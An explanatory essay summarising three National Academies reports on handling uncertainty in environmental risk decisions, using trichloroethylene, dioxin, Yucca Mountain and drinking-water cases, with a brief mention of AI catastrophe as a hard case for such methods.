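# National Academies advice on uncertainty in risk decisions, and its use for AI risk

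## The three reports and the practice they set out to change

Between 1996 and 2013, three committees of the US National Academies advised federal regulators on how to make decisions when the scientific estimate of a risk is uncertain. Their reports are the National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996), the National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) and the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013). Most of their examples concern hazards to health and the environment, especially chemicals, and the last two committees wrote for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). But officials in other fields also often have to permit, restrict or ban something before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem, although none of the committees discussed AI.

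The National Academies began with the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered in 1863 as a private, nonprofit, self-governing society of scholars. The charter requires it to advise the federal government on scientific and technical matters. The National Academy of Engineering (1964) and the Institute of Medicine (1970) were established under the same charter. The National Research Council, which the Academy of Sciences organized in 1916, runs most of the studies. Typically an agency pays for a study, the Council chooses a committee for its expertise and balance of viewpoints, the committee writes a report, and a separate group reviews it before publication. The agency may adopt all, some or none of the advice, and the committee doesn't have to agree with the agency. *Science and Decisions* includes a notice that all its conclusions are the authors' own and may differ from the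 views of the agency that funded it.

### The Red Book and its four steps

The practice that the three committees wanted to change goes back to an earlier Academy study, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book. By the early 1980s critics had attacked federal decisions on many substances, including saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation and asbestos. Congress directed the Food and Drug Administration to commission a study of how agencies estimate such risks. Reformers wanted to move the scientists who estimate risks into a separate organization from the officials who regulate, and to write uniform guidelines for drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. The committee recommended the guidelines but not the reorganization, because it thought the basic problem was missing data, which reorganizing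 would not supply.

In the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the committee defined two terms that regulators still use. *Risk assessment* is the scientific estimate of what harm may occur, how likely it is and to whom, including the uncertainties. *Risk management* is the choice of what to do about the risk, based on that estimate and on cost, engineering, law, politics and values. Keeping the two apart is meant to stop an official's preference for or against regulating from influencing the science.

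The committee then divided risk assessment into four steps. Trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent found in air, soil and groundwater, illustrates them well because the Institute of Medicine committee later described the evidence on it and the gaps in that evidence.

In *hazard identification*, assessors work out whether a substance can cause the harm. Studies of workers link trichloroethylene to liver cancer, kidney cancer and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, but these links may not be causal. In laboratory studies, the solvent causes liver and lung cancer in mice and kidney and testicular cancer in rats. This is fairly strong evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't show how large the risk is for someone with a trace of the solvent in their tap water.

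*Dose-response assessment* estimates how the chance of harm depends on the amount a person takes in. Toxicologists usually give one group of animals the highest dose it can tolerate, a second group half that dose, and a third group none. They use high doses because a test at low doses would need far more animals to detect an effect. People mostly take in much less, so assessors fit a curve to the results and extend it down to doses for which they have no tumor data.

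The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated risk at low doses. In a hypothetical experiment, the top dose gives tumors to 10 percent of the animals. Half that dose should give tumors to 5 percent if risk rises in proportion to dose, or 2.5 percent if risk rises with the square of the dose. In a group of 50 mice, that is a difference of about one mouse, which could be due to chance. At a thousandth of the top dose, however, the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000 with the proportional curve and 1 in 10 million with the squared curve. It may be zero with a curve that has a threshold, meaning a dose below which the substance does no harm.

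The National Academies committee illustrated this with real data from a single experiment on mice with benzopyrene, another carcinogen. It showed five curves that fit the results about equally well but diverged widely at the doses regulators care about. Biology narrows the choice a little. The committee thought most specialists would reject one of the five curves because nobody could conceive of a mechanism behind it. Larger experiments also help only to a limited extent. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumor incidence by 1 percent, whereas agencies often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

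As a result, estimates of trichloroethylene's potency, the cancer risk per unit of exposure, vary widely. The Institute of Medicine committee reported that they differ by up to a factor of 100 across human studies and by a factor of more than 500 across animal studies. The choice of curve explains part of the spread in the animal estimates.

*Exposure assessment* covers who takes in the substance, by what route, how much and for how long. Measurements are usually incomplete, so assessors fill the gaps with estimates, for example by applying readings from a few workers to a whole industry. Habits matter a good deal, since someone who uses a solvent in a small, badly ventilated room breathes in far more vapor than someone who uses it outdoors. Assessors also look for groups who may be especially susceptible, such as pregnant women, the very young and people in poor health.

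In *risk characterization*, assessors combine the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of harm and describe the uncertainties from the earlier steps. Suppose a hypothetical town of 50,000 people has trichloroethylene in its well water, and the lowest potency from the human studies implies one extra cancer per million residents over a lifetime. The highest potency, 100 times greater, implies one per 10,000. The town can then expect 0.05 extra cancers (probably none) at the lowest potency, or five at the highest. Two assessors who both follow the four steps correctly may therefore give the agency different advice, with the low estimate providing no reason to act and the high one providing grounds for a strict standard.

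### Defaults, and a committee that could not agree

Two competent assessors can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and an assessor who knows which conclusion the agency would like can pick the curve that produces it. The Red Book committee's remedy was the *default*, a standard assumption that assessors use where data are missing. For carcinogens, the EPA adopted a straight line at low doses with no threshold, so cutting the dose by a factor of 1,000 cuts the risk by the same factor. Anyone who believes that a particular chemical has a threshold may argue for one but must provide evidence.

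For harms other than cancer, defaults are mostly safety factors, which are older than the Red Book. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) traces them to two Food and Drug Administration scientists of the early 1950s, O. G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman. They cited data suggesting that the average person might be up to 10 times as sensitive as a laboratory animal, and that some people might be up to 10 times as sensitive as the average person. They therefore divided the highest dose without observed effect in animals by 100. If that dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the human limit would be 0.5. Fitzhugh and Lehman claimed only a reasonable certainty of no harm at that level and did not try to estimate the probability of harm.

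Defaults make assessments consistent and predictable, and they let an agency act before the research is complete. But they also hide how much is unknown. The straight-line default yields an upper bound, with the true risk somewhere between zero and that figure. Nobody knows how far the bound lies above the truth, and the Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that the gap may differ from one chemical to the next, so two chemicals with the same official risk may not be equally dangerous. Defaults are also hard to replace. Assessors tend to keep a default unless the new data are clearly less uncertain, but they can seldom make that comparison because nobody can generally say how uncertain the default is.

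The 1994 committee took up this problem. Congress had ordered its study in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which listed 189 hazardous air pollutants for the EPA to control. In the part of its report called *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the committee judged that the EPA had been reasonable to adopt defaults, and told the agency to state its principles for choosing each one and for deciding what quality of evidence would justify departing from it. Without such principles, departures could be as arbitrary as the choices the defaults had replaced.

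The committee could not agree on what the principles should be. Some members favored "plausible conservatism", the use of scientifically respectable models that are unlikely to understate the risk by much. Others wanted the estimate most likely to be true. Members also disagreed about whether a scientific committee should choose at all, since the choice depends on how one weighs unnecessary regulation against preventable deaths. The committee printed both positions as appendices. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued for judging every default by both its plausibility and its caution. In the opposing appendix, Roger McClellan and Warner North replied that the EPA's defaults were already conservative and that the agency should make fuller use of the available science. The members were specialists looking at the same evidence, and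 they disagreed largely over a question of policy within the supposedly scientific half of the process.

### Who asked for the three reports, and what they got

*Understanding Risk* had eight sponsors: four federal departments (Defense, Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services), the EPA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two industry bodies. According to the original charge, decisions about risk often break down at the fourth step, when someone has to translate the information in a risk assessment into a form that a manager or the public can use. Most of the sponsoring agencies then sent the committee a letter that interpreted the charge much more broadly and raised economics, fairness and the dialogue between assessors and managers before an assessment is complete. The committee discussed this with them and adopted a wider task statement, according to the National Research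 Council preface.

The 1996 committee then rejected the premise of the charge. The Red Book committee had treated characterization as a summary at the end of the process that required no new scientific knowledge or concepts. The opening chapter of *Understanding Risk* called that view "seriously deficient". A faithful translation of the science is of little use if the science addresses a question that the people deciding never had. In the invented town above, residents might mainly want to know who pays for a new well, or why their district has three polluted sites and the next one none, and they could learn neither from a perfect potency estimate. The 1996 committee still defined *risk characterization* as a synthesis and summary of information about a hazard that meets the needs of the affected parties as well as the officials. Its main answer was that such a summary can't simply be added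 at the end, because it can be only as good as the process that produces it. The committee wanted the coming decision to shape that process from the start, with repeated rounds of discussion among the affected parties that would guide the analysis and draw on its results.

*Science and Decisions* began when the EPA's National Center for Environmental Assessment asked for short-term and long-term recommendations to keep the agency's assessments in step with current science and make them relevant to its decisions. The National Research Council committee found that many assessments were taking 10 to 20 years. The one for trichloroethylene had been under way since the 1980s, and in 2006 another Academy committee had urged the EPA to finish it with the data already available. Meanwhile, state and federal agencies went on making decisions without it. The 2009 committee kept the four steps but changed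 what comes before them. It recommended a three-phase framework in which officials first set out the options for dealing with a problem. Assessors then estimate the risk under each option, including doing nothing, in no more detail than the choice requires.

The EPA also commissioned the 2013 report, this time from the Institute of Medicine. The agency asked how best to use and communicate quantitative information about uncertainty when managing environmental risks to human health. The committee answered that the EPA had concentrated on uncertainty in its health estimates and neglected uncertainty in other factors in its decisions, above all costs and the availability of technology. According to the Institute of Medicine summary, the committee also advised the EPA to undertake elaborate uncertainty analysis only where the result could change the decision, and to explain in its decision documents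 how uncertainty had affected the outcome.

### Probability and the kinds of uncertainty

All of these committees speak of the probability of harm, but "probability" can mean two things. It can be a *frequency*, such as the 10 percent tumor rate when 5 of 50 mice developed tumors, which anyone can check by counting. It can also be a *degree of belief*. When a toxicologist puts the chance that trichloroethylene has a threshold at 90 percent, the figure is a measure of the toxicologist's confidence, because there is only one trichloroethylene and so no set of cases to count. The National Academies committee of 1994 held that a probability attached to a scientific theory is likely to be of this subjective kind. It thought such numbers could be useful to officials, but that the methods for obtaining them were "essentially untried in a regulatory context".

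The kinds of uncertainty differ in what people can do about them. *Variability* means real differences between people, places or times, such as how much well water each resident drinks. Research can describe these differences but not remove them. *Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the value of a quantity in an accepted model, such as the concentration of solvent in a particular well. *Model uncertainty* means not knowing which description of cause and effect is right, as with the curves that fit the same mouse data. *Deep uncertainty* is so basic that the parties cannot agree on the models or the probabilities. One of the Institute of Medicine committee's examples is the movement of radioactive material out of an underground repository over the next 100,000 years.

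AI catastrophe, meaning advanced AI systems killing people on a vast scale or permanently taking control away from them, is a hard test of advice that grew out of such cases. It has never happened, so there is no observed frequency to use. Experiments on present AI models are the closest equivalent to tests on dosed mice, but specialists disagree on how to extrapolate from them to more capable systems. Their probability estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, whereas the estimates for trichloroethylene differ by a factor of 500 and are based on tumor counts.

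## Starting from the decision and its options

All three committees wanted agencies to work out what choice they faced and then design the assessment around it. The 1996 National Research Council committee distinguished "getting the science right", which takes sound data and methods, from "getting the right science", which means studying the questions the decision depends on. It described two projects in which it thought the government had neglected the right science, and one that had started from the decision.

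### Dioxin, Yucca Mountain and the Everglades

In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a family of toxic compounds released by waste incinerators and some industrial processes. The main dispute was over how cancer risk changes with dose at low doses. If risk rises in proportion to dose, existing data imply that TCDD, one form of dioxin, is among the most carcinogenic chemicals known. Under another hypothesis, the same data imply that it is much less dangerous. EPA staff reviewed about $1 billion worth of research in a 2,000-page document and then wrote a 96-page risk characterization. The dispute continued, and the authors and their critics agreed that settling it would take much more research.

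The National Research Council committee asked what officials would do with a better estimate of dioxin's potency. They would probably use it to write permits for factories, choose sites for incinerators, set policy on Vietnam veterans exposed to dioxin, and clean up contaminated land. But these decisions also involve many other chemicals and harms besides cancer. A better dose-response curve also wouldn't show people living near a proposed incinerator how the incinerator would affect the value of their homes. The example is a little less clear-cut than the committee suggested, because a potency estimate is useful in hundreds of local decisions and no single town would pay for one. Still, the EPA had put a lot of money into one input to these decisions and had no plan for the others.

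When the US government studied Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for burying nuclear waste, it left out the option of keeping the waste in storage at the surface. Since the 1950s, US policy had been to bury waste from civilian nuclear power permanently, and by 1996 the mountain was the only site under consideration. The government had spent billions of dollars studying how radioactive material might leak from proposed repositories. Each round of technical objections led to more studies, which convinced many specialists that the site was potentially acceptable but did not convince most Nevadans. According to the National Research Council, part of the disagreement was about which decision needed to be made. The studies addressed whether the mountain would hold the waste, while many opponents doubted that anyone needed a permanent repository yet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged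 surface storage acceptably safe well into the 21st century, but nobody had thoroughly compared the costs and risks of continuing it for decades with those of burial. Surface storage was in effect the do-nothing option, and without an estimate of its costs and risks, even a perfect study of the mountain could not show that burial was better.

The committee's favorable example was a project on the Florida Everglades, part of the Man and the Biosphere Program that the State Department organized. Over several years, more than 100 natural and social scientists considered how to manage the region's surface water. Endangered species, the drinking water of nearby cities and the livelihoods of sugar growers were at stake. The group began by describing the condition people would want the ecosystem to be in, rather than by estimating each of these risks under the plans already proposed, which would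 have been the usual approach. It then looked for patterns of development and forms of government compatible with that condition. This produced policy options that nobody had considered before. The committee said only that they might be more acceptable, socially and ecologically, than the alternatives. The case is therefore good evidence that starting from goals can lengthen the list of options, but it provides little evidence that the added options work.

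The list of options also depends on what officials believe the problem is. In the early 1990s California was spraying the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly, a threat to its $2 billion fruit and vegetable industry. The National Research Council committee noted that much of the risk analysis concerned residents' health, including whether people told to stay indoors during spraying would do so. All of it assumed that the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit, so that spraying could eradicate them. Critics argued that the flies were already breeding in the state. If the critics were right, spraying would not work as claimed, and the useful comparison was between chemical and biological control. Similarly, 1970s studies comparing the risks of coal and nuclear power left out the option of slowing growth in electricity demand.

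### The three phases

The 2009 National Academies committee turned the principle into a procedure. Under the older practice, an agency that saw a signal of possible harm, such as a positive animal test or a cluster of disease, asked how likely and how serious the harm was. The committee wanted officials to respond to the same signal by asking what they could do about it and what they would need to know to choose. Earlier panels had also called for attention to options, but the committee said its key change was to move them to the beginning.

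Phase I, *problem formulation and scoping*, starts with the signal. Officials and affected parties describe the problem and its source, and list the possible actions, usually including doing nothing. They also decide which assessments of risk, cost and feasibility they need, and by when. In the invented town of 50,000 people with trichloroethylene in its well, the options might be to do nothing, to install a filter that removes 90 percent of the solvent for $2 million, or to drill a clean well for $10 million.

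In Phase II, *planning and conduct of risk assessment*, assessors use those options and questions to plan which groups and exposures to study and in how much detail. They then carry out the Red Book's four steps for present conditions and again for each option, including any risks that an option would increase. Engineers have to tell them how each option would change people's exposure. Finally, someone checks whether the assessment has passed peer review and whether it can distinguish the options. If it can't, the assessors return to planning. Phase II produces an estimate of the risk under each option, with its uncertainties.

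The potency estimates ran from 1 to 100 extra cancers per million people, which meant between 0.05 and 5 cancers in the town if nobody acted. Suppose the agency will pay up to $10 million to prevent one cancer. Even at the highest potency, the new well prevents only half a case more than the filter and costs $8 million more. That is $16 million per additional cancer prevented, so the well isn't worth its price. The filter is worth its price if the potency is above about 4 per million, so the assessors only have to find out whether it is above that level instead of narrowing down the whole hundredfold range. Nobody could have known that without first knowing the options and their prices.

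In Phase III, *risk management*, officials use these estimates, the costs, the technical findings and the legal requirements to compare the options. They choose one and publish a justification that explains how the uncertainties affected the choice. They also decide whether to check later that the decision worked.

The committee proposed no change for one large class of decisions, those about new pesticides. Companies that want to sell one already have to supply a standard set of data, and the committee thought those requirements served the purpose of Phase I. It expected the rest of the EPA to need a long transition, beginning with demonstration projects. It described its own three worked examples, on electricity generation, drinking water and the solvent methylene chloride, as stylized. In 2009, the argument for the procedure therefore rested largely on logic and on the procedure's resemblance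 to decision analysis, which other fields had used for decades.

### Uncertain costs and technology, and what the law allows

In the town example, the agency knew the filter's price and performance, but real agencies seldom know either. The 2009 committee included costs and technology among the things to weigh in Phase III, but as the Institute of Medicine committee pointed out in 2013, it did not discuss how uncertain they are or how that should affect a decision. The later committee kept the three phases but also addressed uncertainty about costs and technology, beginning with a list of the main unknowns in Phase I. If the town's filter could cost anywhere from $1 million to $4 million, the potency at which it becomes worthwhile could range from about 2 to 9 per million. Getting bids from contractors might then help the agency more than another mouse study.

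The EPA's 2000 analysis of arsenic in drinking water shows how unevenly uncertainty was usually treated. According to the Institute of Medicine, the summary gave a low and a high figure for the benefits, based on the number of bladder cancers avoided. It gave costs for four possible standards, two categories of plant and two discount rates (the rates at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits), but no range for uncertainty in the engineering estimates. Readers could easily have concluded that only the toxicologists were unsure of their numbers.

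The cost of complying with a rule is hard to predict because it depends on the age of each plant, whether the owner was going to close it anyway, and how strictly states enforce the rule. The rule can also change the cost by enlarging the market for control equipment and giving firms a reason to invent something cheaper. A few studies have compared predictions with results. The Institute of Medicine committee cited a 2005 review by the White House Office of Management and Budget, which found that agencies often overestimated costs but overestimated benefits by more. Harrington (2006) also found that agencies had overestimated total costs, but found no bias in the ratio of benefits to costs. These findings conflict on whether regulations usually turn out worse than predicted. Both give agencies reason to check their predictions against results, which few would do without a plan.

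An agency can sometimes design a rule to account for uncertainty. In 1996 the EPA wanted to cut emissions from heavy diesel engines. One promising technology fed exhaust back into the engine, but sulfur in the fuel caused corrosion. The agency didn't know how far sulfur levels would fall, or how low they had to be, so it set a timetable for a future standard and scheduled a feasibility review for 1999. In 2000, at a time when fuel contained up to 500 parts per million of sulfur, it reported that a maximum of 30 would limit the corrosion. A separate rule required much cleaner fuel from the 2007 model year, and manufacturers developed new controls in the meantime. The Institute of Medicine committee approved of the approach and thought that a scheduled review can encourage research. However, people keep breathing the exhaust while the agency waits for more information.

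The law determines how much of this information officials may use. The Institute of Medicine committee set out the rules for several EPA programs, and they differ even within a single statute:

| Decision | May the EPA weigh cost and feasibility? |
|---|---|
| Setting national air quality standards | No, although states may do so when planning how to meet them |
| Listing a substance as a hazardous air pollutant | No |
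| Setting technology-based emission limits for a listed pollutant | Yes |
| Setting the health goal for a drinking-water contaminant, which is not enforceable | No |
| Setting the enforceable limit for the same contaminant | Yes |

These rules also affect which kinds of uncertainty analysis are useful. Where agencies may consider only health, the Institute of Medicine committee expected them to rely on safety factors, analysis of health risks and the study of scenarios. Where they may also consider cost, they can add cost-benefit analysis, with ranges for both costs and benefits. The committee still saw some value in studying costs that an official may not use to set a standard, since two ways of meeting it may differ greatly in price or in jobs lost. The 2009 committee suspected that the laws leave more room than officials assume. In the words of the National Research Council introduction,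 they "appear to constrain, or have traditionally been interpreted as constraining" the options. Where a law does rule out a better option, the committee thought the EPA could at least use the framework to show what would be lost by excluding it.

### Objections to naming the options first

The National Academies committee listed four objections to its framework and answered each of them. Outside critics focused instead on its proposals for dose-response curves, judging by the published criticisms cited in a 2012 review of the debate by Joseph Rodricks and Jonathan Levy, who both served on the committee. Because the committee raised the four objections itself, its replies need closer scrutiny than they would if an opponent had already tested them.

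The most serious objection is that the framework lets politics influence the science, which the Red Book committee had tried to prevent. If assessors know the options and can guess which one their superiors prefer, they may shade the estimate without being asked. The National Academies committee replied that assessors can know the options without helping to choose among them, and that this does not entitle managers to alter the analysis. It also argued that keeping assessors ignorant of the options offers little protection, because a manager can still order them to "make the risk look smaller (bigger)". Its safeguards were written guidelines for assessments, clear roles for each side, a public record of assumptions and judgments, and an independent review of selected decisions each year, with a published report.

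This is a fair answer to the charge that officials will tamper with the estimate, but they can also tamper with the list of options. Suppose a neighboring town could supply clean water by pipeline for $3 million. The pipeline would prevent every case, and at a potency above 20 per million it would be a better buy than the filter. If an official who favors the filter leaves the pipeline out, nobody has a reason to ask whether the potency exceeds 20, and the town could miss its best option even if the assessors make no mistakes.

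The National Academies committee conceded that someone could manipulate the framework in this way, but replied that managers already do so quietly when they ask assessors to evaluate a single control they have already picked. Under its proposal, the EPA would have to respond in writing to every option anyone suggested, either by estimating its effects or by explaining why another option is better in every respect. That would make an omission easier to spot. But the committee also wanted a team of senior EPA officials to draw up the preliminary options, and the agency itself to submit decisions for yearly review. Unless outsiders choose which decisions to examine, the agency could hold back those that most need review.

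Another worry was that comparing many options would make slow assessments slower. The committee answered that once assessors have built a model to evaluate one option, running it for others takes little extra time. This is true of the filter, the well and the pipeline, which all reduce exposure to the same solvent, but less so when an option brings in a new hazard. If the factory that polluted the well switches to another degreaser, assessors have to start again with a different chemical. The committee thought that such trade-offs belong in any assessment of similar scope, but its framework encourages a wider scope. The committee said that if the results remain too uncertain to separate the options, officials must either decide on other grounds or pay for more research.

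Starting from options could also draw attention away from hazards that nobody has noticed. The National Academies committee came closest to addressing this problem when it discussed cases in which officials can't yet tell whether a threat is large enough to need intervention. It said that agencies could still do an assessment just to measure the threat, and that they should attend to both problems and interventions, though it thought they had focused too much on analyzing problems. But this advice applies once there is some sign of a threat, and an untested chemical may never produce one. Rodricks and Levy described the result as a hidden default, in which regulators treat chemicals without significant toxicity data as if they carried no risk. The committee recommended replacing this default with an explicit assumption about untested chemicals, which would give officials an estimate before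 any test had indicated a hazard.

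## Combining analysis with deliberation

Officials who start from the options still have to decide whom to ask about them. The 1996 committee thought agencies asked too few people and asked them too late, after most of the decision-making was done. The National Research Council defined *analysis* as answering factual questions with rigorous methods that other specialists can repeat and check. It defined *deliberation* as any process, formal or informal, in which people raise issues and consider them together. They may weigh evidence, bargain or try to persuade one another, and they don't have to reach agreement. The committee called repeated rounds of the two an *analytic-deliberative process*.

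Scientists already deliberate when they review each other's papers and argue about whether the data support the conclusions. The National Research Council committee wanted officials and affected people to join such discussions while analysts were still choosing what to study. But without good analysis, discussion can produce promises that nobody can keep. In 1989 the US government agreed to clean up its nuclear weapons site at Hanford, Washington, by 2018, because 30 years sounded reasonable. The committee pointed out that one milestone in the agreement was to remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the groundwater, which no existing technology could do.

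### A negotiation over drinking water

The committee's fullest example of the process concerns chlorine. Water suppliers add it to kill microbes, but it reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products, some of which cause cancer. In 1992 the EPA invited the main interest groups to negotiate a rule on these by-products.

The EPA began with what the committee calls *diagnosis*, which means working out what kind of decision lies ahead, who has a stake in it and what the law requires. According to the National Research Council case history, the agency had agreed with a litigant to propose a rule by June 1994, but it lacked the data to defend one and expected a fight over any proposal. It hired a firm to interview more than 40 agencies, suppliers and advocacy groups, and learned that the parties held only a few distinct positions and were willing to bargain. It then proposed 17 negotiators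 and added one more after public review. Chlorine suppliers also wanted a seat. They knew the technology but had an obvious interest in selling chlorine, so they joined a technical working group instead. Three experts advised negotiators whose organizations had no specialists.

The negotiators soon disagreed about what the problem was. The EPA had framed it as a trade-off between two risks, since less chlorine means fewer by-products but more microbes. Some negotiators replied that if suppliers first removed the organic matter, by filtering the water or protecting the land it drains from, they would need less chlorine and could largely avoid the trade-off. The negotiators heard from 23 specialists at a workshop, and new data suggested that protecting the land would help but would not be enough. They never settled on one framing, but they agreed on what a good rule had to achieve, including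 protection of health, a reasonable price and fairness between communities.

These criteria guided the analysis. Suppose a rule requires every supplier to remove 99.99 percent of viruses. If one town's source has a million viruses in a given volume, 100 remain after treatment. If another town's source has 1,000 in the same volume, only 0.1 remain on average. The same rule would protect the two towns unequally, so the negotiators asked the working group how much source water varies across the country. They also asked it to compare treatment technologies, and within three weeks the group had defined 31 scenarios and evaluated 10 of them.

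Each answer tended to raise another question. When the negotiators saw the cost per household, they asked for the national cost, and the working group replied that it first needed better data on untreated water. The lack of those data kept coming up. After eight meetings, the negotiators decided to act on what they knew and collect the rest. They proposed limits on by-products, stricter treatment of surface water, and a rule requiring large suppliers to gather the missing data. The limits were provisional, and negotiators who wanted stricter ones insisted on very low placeholder limits for a second stage so that everyone would have a reason to return to the negotiations.

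One negotiator, who represented small, mostly rural suppliers, left early and took his case to Congress after the others rejected his proposals. In 1994 the Senate passed amendments that eased the burden on small suppliers. Elsewhere in its report the committee described the negotiation as overturned, but according to its own case history, the bill failed for unrelated reasons before becoming law. The negotiation did lead to a regulation, with a limit of 80 parts per billion for one major group of by-products. The same interest groups returned for a second round in 1999, which led to a proposal for stricter standards in 2003. The episode is good evidence that a party can go around a negotiation, although politicians did not overturn this one.

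### Three reasons for asking more people

The National Research Council committee gave three reasons for broad participation. One is that people have a democratic right to a say in decisions about risks they will bear, whether or not their involvement improves the decision. Another is that they know things the specialists don't. Farmworkers, for example, know how crews apply a pesticide, which determines how much of it workers take in.

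The last reason is that deliberation can help people accept a decision. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operator wanted to vent radioactive krypton gas, but neighbors didn't believe assurances that the risk was minor. The governor consulted two environmental organizations that represented the opposition, and approved the venting once the organizations were satisfied that they understood the risk and could accept it.

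In the 1996 report, the committee expected participation by non-scientists to improve the science as well as the policy. Local knowledge can correct an analyst's assumptions, and discussion can reveal which disagreements more data would settle and which come from differences in values. This argument is strongest where there are several kinds of harm, the science is uncertain and many people distrust it.

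Any of the three benefits can occur without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other two. For example, a public hearing can honor a democratic right without changing any estimates, and a publicity campaign can win acceptance for a bad decision.

### Matching the process to the decision

An agency that issues thousands of permits a year can't negotiate each one for eight months. The National Research Council committee doubted that any simple scheme could sort all risk decisions, but it described five common classes:

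| Class of decision | Example | Suggested process |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with narrow impact | A permit to release a little waste into a river | A standard procedure that a broad group helps to design and review |
| Repeated, with wide impact | A permit for a power plant | A standard procedure, with changes for controversial cases |
| Unique, with wide impact | The repository at Yucca Mountain | Extensive analysis, with broad participation at every step |
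| General description of a hazard | The health risks of dioxin | As much care as for a unique decision, plus a search for affected groups |
| Policy for risk analysis | The choice of a dose-response curve | Special efforts to find and involve affected groups |

The last two classes are easy to neglect because they don't concern a particular town or factory. Few residents would attend a meeting about a default curve, even though it may influence hundreds of later decisions.

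The committee suggested eight steps for planning a process. Staff look at the hazard and how well scientists understand it, the law, the purpose of the decision, the affected parties, the time and money available, and the support they need from their organization. They then draft a process and discuss it within the agency. The committee warned them to treat the result as tentative, because a first diagnosis of the situation can be wrong.

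This happened in the California Comparative Risk Project, which ranked environmental problems to help the state set priorities. Under the original plan, technical committees would rank the risks to health, ecosystems and social welfare, and most other people would be involved only at the end. According to *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, critics argued that specialists working alone might ignore how unequally risks fall on different groups. The state changed the plan and set up a committee on environmental justice, and equity became one of the ranking criteria.

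Trade organizations then complained to the press and the governor that the broader project played down science in favor of people's values and fears, because it counted harms such as the loss of peace of mind. The state released the report in an election year but didn't publicize it, and apparently never used the rankings. The redesign had made the analysis more complete, but also made it easier for opponents to call the project unscientific.

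### The dispute over single-number summaries

The project's advisory committee also declined to merge the three rankings into one, partly because it doubted that anyone could combine such different harms in a technical way. The 1996 committee had similar doubts about methods that reduce a decision to one number. The best known of these methods calculates *net benefit*, the dollar value of everything an option achieves minus its cost.

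In the invented town with trichloroethylene in its well, the filter was a better buy than a new well when preventing a cancer was valued at $10 million. But some residents may think that preventing a cancer is worth $20 million when the victim never agreed to the risk. At that value and the highest potency, the new well has the higher net benefit, at $90 million (five cases prevented, minus its $10 million cost), compared with $88 million for the filter (4.5 cases, minus $2 million). No toxicologist can say which value is right, and a reader who sees only the final figures won't know that the choice depended on it.

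The National Research Council committee listed other judgments that such a number can hide. Analysts must decide whether a child's life counts for more than an adult's, how much to discount harms far in the future, and how to compare a natural habitat with economic activity. The committee therefore opposed proposals to make cost-benefit analysis, or a count of expected cancers, the sole or main basis for decisions. It cited Kenneth Arrow and other economists, who thought cost-benefit analysis could be very helpful but was "neither necessary nor sufficient for designing sensible public policy".

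Such numbers also have advantages. To calculate them, analysts must consider several consequences at once, and the results show which option follows from a given set of values. Agencies also need methods they can apply consistently and defend in court. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that some studies support framing a problem in terms of net benefit rather than risk reduction. Under a rule of reducing risk as far as possible, the town would always choose the well, even if it cost a billion dollars.

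A single number can also help people argue productively if they can see how analysts calculated it. In the late 1980s, the Florida Power Corporation used *multiattribute utility analysis* to choose a site for a coal-fired power plant. In this method, participants list what matters to them and weight each item, and analysts add up the weighted scores for each site. According to the National Research Council, the company's own panel gave 54 of about 100 points to avoiding damage to wetlands, while an advisory group of eight prominent Floridians gave it 15. The group also gave 19 points to being near land that people had already disturbed, which the company hadn't considered.

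Suppose two sites differ only on those two criteria. The first scores 10 out of 10 for wetlands and 0 for being near disturbed land, while the second scores 5 and 10. With the company's weights, the first site leads by 540 to 270. With the advisory group's weights, the second leads by 265 to 150. After hearing the group's reasons, the company cut its wetlands weight to 14 and gave the new criterion a weight of 11, which would also put the second site ahead. In the real search, both groups strongly recommended the site the company chose, and by 1996 licensing was going ahead without opposition.

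The committee wanted the parties to agree in advance on whether to use such a technique, and to be free to question the analysts and ask for different weights. That would have worked in Florida. But the committee offered no rule for when the parties can't agree on the weights. An official who still has to choose may then find net benefit more useful than a record of the disagreement.

### How good is the evidence?

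The 1996 committee admitted that there was little systematic knowledge of what works in public participation. Agencies had seldom reported the results of their efforts, so the committee relied on case studies and its members' experience. It proposed five criteria for success: the science should be sound, it should address the parties' concerns, the process should include the right people, it should give them real influence, and the final summary should be accurate and balanced. The committee suggested checking each criterion by asking specialists, officials or the parties for their opinions, but none of these checks measured whether the risk had fallen.

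In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, Beierle (2000) tried to draw firmer evidence from the case studies. Researchers screened more than 1,800 accounts of public involvement in US environmental decisions since 1970 and kept 239. They scored each on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high. To make the scoring consistent, pairs of researchers practiced on the same cases until they agreed at least two-thirds of the time.

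The researchers had enough information to rate the quality of the outcome in 172 cases, and they rated it high in 117 (68 percent), medium in 31 and low in 24. In one of the best cases, at a nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, the Energy Department credited a citizens' group with designing a cleanup plan that saved more than $2 billion.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass, because a case could count as a success if participants had contributed information or a new idea, even if nobody knew whether this had improved the decision. Only 18 cases had enough information for a score on cost-effectiveness, and half of them scored high. If all 67 unrated cases had turned out badly, the share with high-quality outcomes would fall from 68 to 49 percent. Researchers may also prefer to write about successes, although Beierle argued that many of the studies were dissertations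 that deliberately compared successes with failures. Above all, there was no matching set of decisions made without the public for comparison. More than 80 percent of the cases concerned a single site or geographic feature, so they are weaker evidence about national policy.

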